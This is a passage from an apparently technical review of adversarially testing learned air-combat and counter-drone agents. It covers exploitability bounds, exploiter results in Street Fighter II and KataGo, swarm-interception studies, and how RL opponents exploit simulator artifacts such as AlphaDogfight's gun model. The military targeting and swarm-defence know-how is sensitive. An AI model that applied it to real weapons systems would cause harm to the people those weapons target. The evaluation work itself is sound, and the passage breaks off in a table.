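The result against any trained opponent is therefore a lower bound on blue's exploitability. If red wins 60 percent of even duels, blue's exploitability is at least 0.2, but it could be 1. Training more opponents and keeping the best can raise the bound but cannot make it an upper limit. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "resource-bounded" equilibrium as a result that nobody could improve on with the computing available. The term is useful to testers because it makes clear that a larger search might still find an improvement.

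### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues estimate exploitability by freezing an agent and training an attacker that combines a neural network with a tree search. The attacker has gray-box access, meaning it can query the frozen agent's policy during its search. In card games it does not see the agent's hand, so it uses the agent's past actions to estimate how likely each hand is, then searches using hands sampled with those probabilities.

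The researchers first tested the method on two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where they could also compute exploitability exactly. Attackers with neural networks recovered between 86 and 97 percent of the true value. The researchers then used deliberately bad players as targets in a version of two-player Texas hold'em with restricted bets, and compared their method with local best response, an older method that uses a rule of thumb designed for poker.

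| Agent under attack | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The percentages show how much of the known exploitability each method recovered. A player that always calls has an obvious weakness, but the learned attacker missed almost a third of what it could have won against that player. The older method did better there because its rule of thumb assumes that the opponent always calls. The older method did much worse against the random player because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If an attacker can fall this far short against such simple players, testers shouldn't assume that an attacker comes close to a best response against an autonomous fighter.

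An opponent that plays well in general can miss weaknesses that one trained specifically against blue could exploit. Timbers and colleagues also tested a learned Leduc agent against a near-equilibrium player, which won only about 30 percent of what a best response could have won. An equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit the other side's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that chooses at random only breaks even on average against one that always plays rock. So blue may survive against the best agent from a self-play program only because that agent wasn't trained to exploit it.

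Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one line of play from a program that always resigns, because both are as exploitable as possible. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training the attacker needs. They trained a Go program, and their attacker always learned to beat it by exploiting how it handled scoring at the end of the game. Learning took significantly longer when the program searched further ahead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Trained attackers won about 1.0 per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, and less against versions trained for longer.

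### Exploiters and human players in a fighting game

*FightLadder* directly compares agents' ratings with how often exploiters trained against them win. Its experiments used *Street Fighter II*, with the same character on both sides. The researchers trained agents with five multi-agent methods and picked the highest-rated agent from each method on each side of the screen. They then trained exploiters against each of these agents, using PPO with the same settings every time so that the results would be comparable. The table gives results for the left-side agent first, then the right-side agent, with the exploiters' win rates averaged over three training runs.

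| How the agent trained | Elo rating | Exploiters' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning independently | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, at different learning speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play, against past agents | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | Not given | 99% / 99% |

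On the left side, the league agent's rating was 600 points higher than that of the agent from independent learning. Between two players in the same pool, a gap that large would normally give the higher-rated player a 97 percent chance of winning. But exploiters beat the two agents 94 and 96 percent of the time, a difference well within the variation between training runs. League training had made the agent much better against the rated pool but not noticeably harder to exploit.

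*FightLadder* points out that multi-agent training helped a little, since almost all the agents trained this way did better than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. But win rates so close to 100 percent make the agents hard to compare, and the number of training steps each exploiter needed might have separated them better. The scripted built-in opponent also had a rating of 1541 on the right side, higher than any learned agent there.

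Human players then looked for weaknesses without any training program. The agents resisted somewhat, for example by blocking when a person attacked, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies, such as staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks. A few sessions with human players are easy to run and can reveal a weakness even when a trained attacker has failed.

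### A hundred fights without a defeat

Suppose blue fights a frozen red agent 100 times and never loses. If red's true chance of winning each fight is *q*, and the fights are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰

If a red agent has probability *q* of winning each independent fight, the probability that it wins none of 100 fights is (1 − *q*)^100, which equals 5 percent when *q* is 2.95 percent. After 100 fights without a red win, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that this agent wins less than about 3 percent of such fights. For *n* fights without a red win, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large.

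| Fights without a defeat | Upper limit on red's win rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A side that goes undefeated in ten fights against the red agent could still lose one fight in four over the long run. To show with 95 percent confidence that the red agent wins less than 1 percent of the time, testers need 299 fights without a defeat.

The calculation fails if the fights aren't independent. If both agents always choose the same action in the same situation, and the simulator adds no random variation, 100 fights from one starting position are identical. Testers should draw the starting positions at random, and the limit then applies to that mix of positions. A weakness that appears from only one starting position in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of being missed in 100 fights.

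The 3 percent limit applies only to the red agent that fought. More fights would measure that agent more precisely without showing how other opponents would do. The first Go attacker lost 1,000 straight games to the modified KataGo, which put its win rate below 0.3 percent, but the next attacker still beat the same program.

### Repeating the training

Whether the search finds a weakness depends partly on luck in training. If one training run in five would find a weakness, five independent runs would all miss it 33 percent of the time, and testers would need 14 runs to bring that below 5 percent. They don't know the true success rate in advance, but several runs at least show how much the results vary.

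Choosing the best of several attackers also tends to overstate its win rate. If five attackers each have a true win rate of 50 percent, and testers fly each one 100 times, the best will typically score about 56 percent by luck. Testers should therefore choose the attacker using one set of fights and measure its win rate on another.

The runs should also use different algorithms, because attackers that learn in the same way may miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with thousands of agents, trains three attackers with two learning algorithms and a simple look-ahead method, and keeps the strongest result, which it still calls a lower bound. For air combat, testers could combine PPO and SAC with a search-based attacker and add human players, who worked well in *Street Fighter II*.

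Testers should also plot red's win rate against its training budget. If the curve is still rising when training stops, a larger budget would probably produce a stronger opponent. A flat curve is more reassuring but doesn't rule out further improvement, since the ring attacker in Go improved suddenly after a long plateau.

Testers can also give red an advantage in a dogfight, such as a longer gun range, a faster aircraft or perfect information, and check that it wins more often. With a large enough advantage, red should win nearly every fight. If it still loses with twice blue's speed and gun range, something is probably wrong with the training. This check is adapted from research on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture to cause errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that attacks succeed more often when the attacker may make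 larger changes.

### Planting a weakness

A more demanding test is to give blue a known weakness and see whether the attacker finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test picture, they replaced the defended network's last layer with one trained so that at least one permitted change to the picture was certain to cause an error. Then they ran the same attack that the defense's developers had used to show that it was robust.

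For 11 of 13 published defenses, the original attack failed this test. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4 percent of the time. The evaluation code had an error, and after the researchers fixed the error and ran the attack longer, the attack found the weakness every time. The defense's developers had reported 60 percent accuracy under attack, but the corrected attack reduced it to 1 percent or less.

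Testers could adapt this to a dogfight. They might make blue fly straight for five seconds whenever red is within 3,000 feet and has banked steeply left for three seconds. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, red needs only two seconds on target at 1,750 feet to destroy an undamaged aircraft. The testers would then write a short script that triggers the flaw and measure how often it wins. If the script wins 80 percent of its fights, a new attacker trained with the usual settings and budget should do at least as well. If that attacker wins only 30 percent, the same training method's failure to beat the real blue agent is weak evidence that blue is sound.

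The planted flaw should be neither too easy nor too hard to trigger. If opponents that maneuver at random often trigger it, finding it doesn't show that the learned opponent is strong. If it requires an exact bank angle at an exact distance, even a strong opponent may miss it. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the learned opponent succeeds, then comparing that opponent with random search at the same difficulty.

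Testers can also plant weaknesses of several sizes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) wrote sets of flawed poker players and computed the most that any opponent could win from each. In Leduc poker, the limits ranged from 0.52 big blinds per hand, for a very cautious player, to 3.2 for one that bluffed with weak hands and played its pairs passively. Their learned agent won an average of 1.10 per hand from the eight players it had trained against, about 70 percent of the average limit. It had to work out each player's habits from earlier hands, so an attacker trained against a single player should get closer to the limit. Testers can't compute an exact limit in air combat, but a script that exploits the planted flaw gives them a minimum that the attacker should match.

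Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Two of the 13 image evaluations passed although they were flawed. In one, random search found the planted weakness more than 75 percent of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had aimed it at the wrong target, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Training a capable red agent against an outdated version of blue would be a comparable error in combat testing. An attacker may also find a flaw that takes three seconds to trigger but miss one that takes two minutes to set up, so at least one planted flaw should take a long time to set up, as the ring attack in Go did.

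## How are learned opponents used in drone-swarm and counter-drone simulations?

In swarm-defense simulations, developers usually train the defender and script the attackers. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that many recent studies of drone teams hunting a target do the same. A few studies train attackers against a fixed defender or train both sides, but they use small teams or very simple simulators.

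### What changes with many agents

Each added drone multiplies the number of possible team decisions. If each drone chooses one of five maneuvers, a team of ten has about 9.8 million joint actions at every step. Each drone also sees only part of the scene because some of the other drones are out of range or hidden.

Rewards also become harder to interpret. If one of three interceptors catches an intruder, the other two may have blocked its escape or done nothing useful. Working out how much each one contributed is called the credit assignment problem. Finally, freezing blue's policy is no longer enough to give each red drone a stable problem, because its teammates are still learning.

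Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment. The simplest method trains each agent separately and treats the others as part of the environment. Pierron and Lahire say this scales easily but can be unstable when agents depend closely on one another.

The main alternative in air combat research is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the program uses information that no single drone would have, such as the exact position of every aircraft. After training, each drone acts only on its own observations.

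One family of these methods splits the team's expected return into a part for each agent. The simplest version adds the parts up:

Q_team = Q₁(*a*₁) + Q₂(*a*₂) + … + Q_n(*a*_n)

Each drone can then pick the action with the highest value in its own part. For ten drones with five maneuvers each, this means comparing 50 values instead of 9.8 million. However, a sum can't represent actions that help only in combination, such as blocking the left side when a teammate blocks the right. A more flexible method, QMIX, combines the parts with a neural network, but still requires that the team's value never fall when one drone's part rises.

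### Multi-agent PPO step by step

The other main family gives each agent a policy and uses a central network to judge the results. Its best-known member is multi-agent PPO, which Pierron and Lahire call one of the most reliable and widely used methods in the field. The net-carrying drone study used it to train three pursuers and an evader, all with the same maneuverability. To catch the evader, a pursuer has to bring a rigid circular net, mounted below its body, up to it. The pursuers' training works as follows:

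1. The program runs 1,024 copies of the simulated arena in parallel, with a frozen evader in each.
2. Every pursuer feeds its own observation into the same policy network, which returns a total thrust and rates of rotation. The three drones can behave differently because they observe the scene from different places.
3. A separate value network estimates the return the team can expect. It receives the exact state of every drone and the evader's current action.
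4. The program compares what happened with what the value network expected, which gives the advantage of each action.
5. It updates the shared policy with PPO's clipped rule, updates the value network, and collects new flights.

In its simplest form, the advantage in step 4 is

A = R + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)

where V is the value network's estimate. Suppose a pursuer cuts off an escape route. It receives no reward at that moment, but the estimate rises from 4 to 5. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0 + 4.95 − 4 = 0.95, so training reinforces the move even though the catch comes later.

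This only partly solves the credit problem, because the estimate also rises for a teammate that did nothing. The study therefore mixed shared and individual rewards. Every pursuer received 10 points for a catch. A pursuer that crashed lost 30 points, and each pursuer lost a small amount for being far from the evader.

The drones need the value network only during training, so it can use privileged information without giving the finished opponent an unrealistic advantage, unlike an attacker that reads its target's network during the fight. Training both sides took about five and a half hours on a computer with one consumer graphics card.

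### A learned defender against scripted attackers

In some simulations, the defense learns but the swarm does not. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a simulation in which 50 explosive drones attack three protected zones in an area 200 meters square. Four effectors, weapons at fixed positions that can turn to aim, defend the zones. At each step, a learned agent chooses a target for every effector, which gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible assignments.

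The simulated sensors added a typical error of 0.25 to 0.75 meters to each drone's position and identified its size correctly 80 percent of the time. They were worse at identifying explosive power, and correctly identified a medium charge only 40 percent of the time.

Palmas compared the agent with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks:

| | Hand-written rule | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
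| Damage, as a share of the maximum possible | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time effectors spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Weapon utilization | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The rule ranked drones by their distance from the zones, the zones' value and size, and the drones' estimated explosive power. It ignored how fast a drone was flying and which way each weapon was pointing. A weapon could therefore waste time turning toward a high-priority drone while an easier target flew past. That may partly explain the learned agent's advantage in time spent locked on.

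The attacking drones in this study were scripted. They varied in speed, size, payload and route, but the program fixed their routes in advance, and they never reacted to the defenders or learned from earlier attacks. Palmas describes them as "non-adaptive". The results show that the agent allocates targets better than one particular rule, but the study did not test it against a swarm trained to exploit its choices. The study used a single-agent form of PPO, with one network controlling all four effectors. A mask kept the network from choosing drones that were already destroyed or had already hit something. With the mask, the network learned from about a tenth as much simulated experience as ordinary PPO needed.

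In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learned defenders surround an attacking swarm and herd it. The researchers tested the defenders against three organized attack patterns, including some not used in training. In one test, the defenders split into subgroups to handle two swarms at once. In another, a second swarm appeared after the defenders had surrounded the first, so they guided the first swarm toward the second and treated the two as one. These tests are harder than repeating the training scenario, but the attackers still followed patterns set by the researchers.

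### Learned attackers against a fixed defender

The net-carrying drone study includes a small search for failures in a scripted defense. The scripted pursuers flew toward the evader's current position while steering away from each other and the arena's walls. They caught a scripted evader in 50.9 percent of 10,000 ten-second contests. The researchers then trained an evader against these pursuers, and the catch rate fell to 2.4 percent.

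The learned evader had found a weakness in the script. Pursuers that head for where the target is, instead of where it is going, can chase an agile target indefinitely without reaching it. The simulator modeled quadrotor flight in detail, but it gave both sides the exact positions and velocities of all the drones, so the experiment did not test detection or tracking.

### SUB-PLAY and attackers with a partial view

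*SUB-PLAY* tests whether attackers can learn to beat a team they can only partly observe. The attackers know how many opponents there are and can practice against them, but can't inspect their policies. The defending team's policies stay fixed, and in the study's formal model the defenders see the full state.

The method divides the attack into smaller games according to how many defenders an attacker can see. With three defenders, there are four games, one each for seeing zero, one, two or three of them. Each attacker learns a separate policy for each game and switches between policies during the contest.

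Some of these games come up much less often than others. If an attacker has a 75 percent chance of seeing each of three defenders, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = C(3, *k*) · 0.75^*k* · 0.25^(3 − *k*)

where C(3, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* defenders out of three. The attacker sees all three 42 percent of the time and none of them only 1.6 percent of the time, so the policy for the second case gets very little practice. The method therefore copies some experience from one game to the others, more often between similar games and more often into those with little data. It also keeps the best policy found so far for each game.

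The researchers used two simple two-dimensional environments in which a team of "predators" tries to touch faster "prey". The predators were the frozen victims, and the prey were the attackers. In the first, Predator-prey, the researchers either removed observations at random or limited how far the prey could see. The second, World Communication, adds food, a forest that hides whoever is inside it, and a lead predator that sees everyone and can communicate with the others.

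The table shows how often three predators caught a team of two prey, averaged over 1,000 contests. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Limit on what the prey see | Rule-based prey | Prey trained by self-play | Method from *Adversarial Policies* | SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of observations missing | 90% | 92% | 78% | 58% |
| 50% of observations missing | 92% | 92% | 73% | 58% |
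| Shortest sensor range | 94% | 94% | 73% | 56% |
| Hidden forest | 84% | 70% | 72% | 49% |

In Predator-prey, prey trained by self-play were no harder to catch than rule-based prey, while training prey against the frozen predators exposed a large weakness in the predators. With a quarter of the observations missing, dividing the problem among separate policies that shared no experience gave a catch rate of 83 percent, which was worse for the prey than the method from *Adversarial Policies*. Sharing experience lowered the catch rate to 62 percent, and keeping the best policies lowered it to 58 percent.

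The attackers also trained quickly. Across five combinations of team sizes, from one prey against three predators to four prey against two, training them took an average of 46 minutes with the study's centralized algorithm, while training the victims had taken 32 hours.

*SUB-PLAY* has a smaller lead over stronger alternatives. In a comparison of four methods across 100 settings, it had the lowest catch rate in 65. A method that trained the prey against successively stronger versions of the victims did best in 22.

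It's less clear what the prey had discovered. They usually fled at full speed in different directions to the edge of the map and stayed there. Even when they could not see the predators, the predators' catch rate was only 64 percent, so much of the attack may have been a fixed routine. Real airspace has no such edge, so the routine's success may be a simulator artifact. But the routine did not help against predators that followed hand-written rules, which caught the SUB-PLAY prey slightly more often than they caught rule-based prey. The learned predators' training must therefore have contributed to the weakness.

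The researchers also tried to defend the predators, but five rounds of adversarial training did not stop the attack. Switching the predators between several policies made almost no difference if the attackers had trained against all of those policies. If the attackers had trained against only a third of them, their effectiveness usually fell, in one case by 43 percent, although in a few settings it rose.

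All of these tests took place in the two simulated environments. They are good evidence that attackers can exploit a learned team without a complete view, but they only weakly indicate how often this would work against real interceptors.

### Both sides learning

When both sides learn, each can expose weaknesses in the other that a scripted opponent would not. The net-carrying drone study trained pursuers and evaders in several ways and flew them against each other. The table shows the pursuers' catch rate against three of the evaders.

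| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against scripted pursuers | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, chase current position | 51% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Scripted, aim ahead of the target | 72% | 47% | 20% |
| Trained against the scripted evader | 65% | 44% | 4% |
| Trained against the latest evader only | 69% | 63% | 23% |
| Trained against a pool | 88% | 91% | 88% |

The third row shows why it is risky to test a learned defender only against a script. The pursuers in that row caught 65 percent of scripted evaders but only 4 percent of the evaders trained against a pool. In 84 percent of the contests against the pool-trained evader, at least one pursuer crashed and the evader did not. The evader got no reward for a pursuer's crash. The pursuers crashed because they couldn't follow its maneuvers safely.

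The scripted pursuers caught the pool-trained evader even less often than the evader trained against them, so the latter had not learned a best response to them. It also did poorly against the pool-trained pursuers, which caught it 91 percent of the time.

Results also depend on how directly red controls its drone. The researchers trained another pair of pool-based teams that could only command a velocity, which an autopilot turned into thrust and rotation. Those pursuers caught the evader with the same restriction in 67 percent of contests, but caught the pool-trained evader in the table, which controlled thrust and rotation directly, in only 18 percent. Testers who had limited red to velocity commands would have missed most of the pursuers' weakness.

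The arena makes all of these catch rates hard to apply outside the simulator. Early evaders learned to fly close to the walls because pursuers avoided the boundary, so the researchers confined the evader to a central zone that takes up about 5 percent of the arena's volume. In open sky, the evader would have many more ways to escape. The three pursuers have to coordinate, unlike the single pursuer in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, but three pursuers against one evader is still far from a swarm.

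In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated F-16s in JSBSim with multi-agent PPO, self-play and a curriculum. Each aircraft had separate policies for attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing, plus a "commander" policy that chose among them. In ten-against-ten fights, the teams with commanders won 80 percent of the time.

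Their opponents chose among the three kinds of policy at random, with fixed probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. As in the two-dimensional study described earlier, the result therefore measures the commander's value, not how well the team would do against ten opponents trained to beat it.

The same researchers connected their agents to VR-Forces, so people can fly with or against them. The agents receive the location, orientation and velocity of the other aircraft as network messages, which is more than a radar would provide. The team is also building a way to train agents inside VR-Forces, at about 10 steps per second. At that speed, one copy of the simulator would need about 23 days to run the 20 million steps that each attacker in *Adversarial Policies* trained for. It seems more practical to train opponents in a fast simulator and use the detailed one to check the failures they find.

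### Allocation, saturation and communication

A team whose members all fly well can still lose if they choose the wrong targets, face more attackers than they can handle, or stop receiving information they depend on.

Poor allocation is the weakness with the clearest evidence. In the Palmas study, both defenders had the same weapons and faced the same attacks, so the 11-percentage-point difference in damage came from their choice of targets. A learned attacker might find situations in which a defender's priorities are even worse, but the study didn't train one.

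Whether a swarm saturates the defense depends on how many shots the defense can fire before the drones arrive. In the same simulator, a drone flying straight at 20 meters per second takes about six seconds to reach the center of the nearest zone. Each effector needs half a second to recharge, so all four could fire about 50 shots in that time if they never had to turn. Against 50 drones, some shots would miss, so some drones would probably get through even with a perfect choice of targets.

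*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this limit. It plots the average time the defenders need per attacker against the number of attackers. The average falls as attackers are added, then levels off at a number called the "effective size" of the defending swarm. If the effective size is 20, going from 20 to 40 attackers doubles the total time to stop them. If the time attackers take to reach their target is fixed, more of them will get through.

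Testers need to distinguish saturation from poor decisions, because better software can fix only poor decisions. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) offers a comparison that can help, although it doesn't involve learning. It simulated 25 defenders protecting a valuable unit from 100 attackers. The defenders' weapons had 50 percent more range and twice the rate of fire. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers broke through and destroyed the unit. When the researchers optimized the defenders' paths, the same number of defenders with the same weapons protected it better, partly by herding the attackers.

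The first defense therefore failed at least partly because its defenders were badly placed. When red wins, testers could likewise check whether an optimized plan would have saved the target with the same forces. If so, blue made poor decisions. If they can't find such a plan, blue may have been outnumbered, and testers can learn little about its software from the fight.

Dependence on communication is the least tested of the three weaknesses. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) trained a drone swarm to withstand denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt its communications. The drones learned when to change leaders, message routes or frequencies. In simulation, they stopped more attacks and recovered faster than drones using the other methods tested. However, the attackers used fixed, random or greedy strategies, and the researchers left learned attackers for future work.

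### Changing the team size, the sensors or the links

Many of these policies can't easily handle a different number of drones. The network in the Palmas study has inputs and outputs for exactly 50 attackers. It could handle 30 if the other 20 were marked as already destroyed, but a fifty-first would require a new network and more training. The net-carrying drones have a similar limit because each one's observation lists the position and velocity of every other drone.

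Developers can avoid this by describing the group instead of its members. The herding policy in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* works with the geometric relationship between the two swarms, so subgroups could use it without retraining. Pierron and Lahire also describe an air combat system by Kong and colleagues that uses an attention mechanism, a kind of network that accepts a varying number of inputs.

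But a network that accepts more opponents won't necessarily fight them well. For example, the *StarCraft II* agent trained with PATROL lost most of its battles after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them. Testers therefore need to train new opponents at each team size they care about, because flying the old opponents in larger numbers would test only whether the old weakness still exists.

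The evidence on sensor noise is more encouraging, at least for attackers. In *SUB-PLAY*, attackers trained with between 25 and 75 percent of their observations missing still worked when a different share in that range was missing. They transferred less well to a full view or to none at all. With a simpler learning algorithm, two prey were caught less often when a quarter of their observations were missing (40 percent of the time) than when they saw everything (49 percent), possibly because the smaller input made learning easier.

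The simulations mostly leave the question open for defenders. Palmas trained and tested the agent with the same sensor errors, so the results don't show what happens if the real errors are larger. One real flight test suggests that learned interceptors can work with imperfect sensors. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a policy in simulation to steer a fixed-wing drone using images from a single camera. The drone then intercepted maneuvering fixed-wing targets in real flight. The flights used only one interceptor, so they couldn't test how a team divides up its targets.

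There is almost no evidence about how learned opponents perform when they lose communication links. According to Pierron and Lahire, many studies of air combat teams assume perfect or nearly perfect communication, and their algorithms have not been tested in degraded conditions. Decentralized execution doesn't remove the problem, because each net-carrying pursuer still needs its teammates' positions to make its own decisions. The simulator supplies those positions, but real drones would have to get them from onboard sensors or a radio link.

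Before training any opponent, testers can measure how much the blue team depends on its messages by running the frozen team against the same attackers with messages intact, delayed and missing. If blue already fails when messages arrive late, testers don't need a learned opponent to find that fault. If blue copes, they can train new attackers under the degraded conditions to see whether losing information has created weaknesses that scripted attackers don't reach.

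## When has the opponent beaten the simulator rather than the system?

A learned opponent has beaten the simulator if its wins depend on something the simulation gets wrong. Testers can check a suspect feature by changing it and seeing whether the opponent still wins. However, a simulator has many features that could be wrong, and the opponent can learn to exploit one that nobody suspects.

### Why training finds simulator errors

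Write W_sim(*r*) for the win rate of red policy *r* in the simulator, and W_real(*r*) for the win rate it would have in reality. The difference between them is the simulator's error for that policy, *e*(*r*):

W_sim(*r*) = W_real(*r*) + *e*(*r*)

Training reinforces whatever raises red's score, whether it exploits a weakness in blue or an error in the simulator. For example, red might gain ten points by confusing blue, or because its simulated engine responds too quickly.

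The simulator probably overstates the win rate of the tactic that scores highest in it. Suppose the average tactic wins 20 percent of its simulated fights and the best one wins 80 percent, and that the real differences between tactics and the simulator's errors are independent and follow bell curves. If the two have the same standard deviation, about half of the best tactic's 60-point lead is error, and it would really win about 50 percent of its fights. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the real differences, about 12 points are error, and it would win about 68 percent.

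Scripted opponents are less prone to exploiting simulator artifacts because their writers describe what an enemy does instead of searching for whatever wins. Blue is as prone to it as red if blue also trained in the simulator. Some of blue's wins may then depend on an artifact, which could keep red from finding a weakness in blue.

### Five kinds of artifact

Physics errors give an aircraft forces or surroundings it wouldn't have in reality. The Norwegian flight model described earlier ignored gravity, so an opponent trained in it could learn to climb without slowing down. Nobody has reported that happening, but artificial surroundings did affect the work on net-carrying drones, where early evaders sheltered near the arena's walls.

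Idealized sensors give an agent information that real equipment would get wrong or miss. The AlphaDogfight simulator, for example, gave every agent its enemy's exact position. According to Search, in real combat warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, radar can give ambiguous range and speed readings, and infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles per hour or more. At that rate, the error reaches about 1,200 feet after 15 minutes, enough to spoil an attack that relies on a target position sent by another aircraft.

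Simplified weapons can reward maneuvers that wouldn't work with real ones. AlphaDogfight replaced the gun with a cone that did damage automatically. Aviation Week's article on the trials, *DARPA*, explains that this meant agents didn't have to be taught when to pull the trigger. An agent could therefore do damage just by sweeping its nose across a target.

Some simulators leave out consequences that would deter a real enemy. Pope and colleagues describe how the AlphaDogfight environment's reward counted damage to the opponent and fell to zero only if the agent was destroyed. An agent that finished with 1 percent of its health received the same reward as an undamaged one that had done the same harm. The published rules also include no penalty for a collision.

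An opponent can win because of a fault in the simulator's scoring or timing rather than because it flew better. The first attack on KataGo won by making the program pass too early, and it depended on computer scoring rules. In AlphaDogfight, the hard deck had a smaller effect. Lockheed Martin's finals agent had won 191 of 300 earlier evaluation fights, and in eight of those wins the opponent had dropped below the deck. Testers could rerun such fights with a lower deck to see whether the opponent would pull up before reaching the ground.

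Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin also found that moving an agent to a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million, even with the same network and inputs. The agent made 50 decisions per second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors round numbers differently but had not confirmed it. They trained their policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two, so that the agents would fly the same way on different hardware.

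### The head-on gun attacks

Heron's agent won AlphaDogfight mainly with head-on gun attacks. Javorsek, who ran the program for DARPA, said afterward that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The published rules let us calculate how much such an attack was worth.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 400 knots each, so they close at 1,350 feet per second. They take 1.85 seconds to cross the gun's zone, from 3,000 feet apart to 500. If one aircraft keeps its nose on the other throughout, the damage it does is

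(1/*v*) ∫ (3,000 − *d*)/2,500 d*d* = 1,250/*v* = 0.93

where *v* is the closing speed in feet per second and the integral runs from *d* = 500 to *d* = 3,000. A single pass removes 93 percent of the opponent's health. At a closing speed below about 740 knots, it would destroy the opponent outright.

Lockheed Martin's agent broke off its attacks inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept attacking. In this example, breaking off at 800 feet reduces the damage an agent deals from 93 to 72 percent. If both agents aimed perfectly, Heron's would leave the pass with 28 percent of its health and Lockheed Martin's with 7 percent. Real fights were messier, but this fits how Heron's agent usually won the first exchange with little health left.

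Noise-free information probably made aiming easier. At 1,000 feet, the damage cone extends only about 17 feet either side of its center, so a 20-foot error in the enemy's position could cause a miss. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the agent's aim "superhuman". But Lockheed Martin's agent had the same information, so that information alone cannot explain why Heron's agent won the final.

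The gun model favored whoever stayed on target at the shortest range. It is unclear whether a real gun would have favored the attack more or less. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target, but this matters less when the target is coming straight in. A real gun also spreads its shots and runs out of ammunition. But a few hits from it might destroy an aircraft much faster than the simulated cone did.

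A real attacker would also have risked a collision. Two aircraft closing at 1,350 feet per second cover the last 500 feet between them in 0.37 seconds. According to Aviation Week, the simulation left out the safety "bubble" that pilots must keep around each aircraft in training. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a manual for student pilots, sets this bubble at 500 feet, forbids tracking a target with guns inside 1,000 feet, and prohibits head-on gun attacks. Another page of the Navy training material bans gun attacks within 45 degrees of the other aircraft's nose, to avoid collisions.

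Banger flew for the Air Force, so the Navy manual shows only the kind of rule he may have trained under. In the example, stopping at 1,000 feet would give up 36 percent of the damage available in a head-on pass, and a ban on head-on attacks would give up all of it. Training habits could therefore help explain why he did so badly at the merge, but they can't explain the final, which had no human pilot.

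| Feature | Could help explain the win over Banger | Could help explain the win over Lockheed Martin's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enemy position | Yes, because he had to judge it by eye and from displays | Not by itself, because both agents had it |
| Gun and damage model | Yes | Yes, because Heron's agent stayed on target at shorter range |
| No cost for a collision | Yes | Yes, because Lockheed Martin's agent broke off first |
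| Pilots' training rules | Yes | No |

Banger also flew without feeling the aircraft's acceleration, which spared him some physical strain but also removed some cues pilots use. Heron's own Ben Bell said the way the organizers ran the competition put the human at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

None of the published accounts shows how much each feature contributed. To measure that, APL could have rerun the fights with one change at a time, such as adding errors to the enemy's position, replacing the cone with simulated bullets, or counting any pass closer than 500 feet as a loss for both sides. A pilot could also have practiced head-on attacks in the simulator before the match. But the features may interact. For example, a collision rule might matter little if noisy sensors already keep the agent from aiming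 at close range.

### Sorting 200 defeats

Suppose red has beaten blue in 200 fights, each from a different starting position. The testers have replayed these fights on a second type of computer to rule out rounding errors, and now want to know how many of the defeats reveal a weakness in blue.

Testers change one part of the simulation at a time and rerun each fight 20 times. Both agents must be free to react, because the controls recorded in the first fight no longer suit the situation once the aircraft are in slightly different positions. A defeat passes the test if red wins at least 10 of the 20 replays. The figures below are invented.

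| Step | What changes | Defeats examined | Defeats that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random errors in what both aircraft observe | 200 | 140 |
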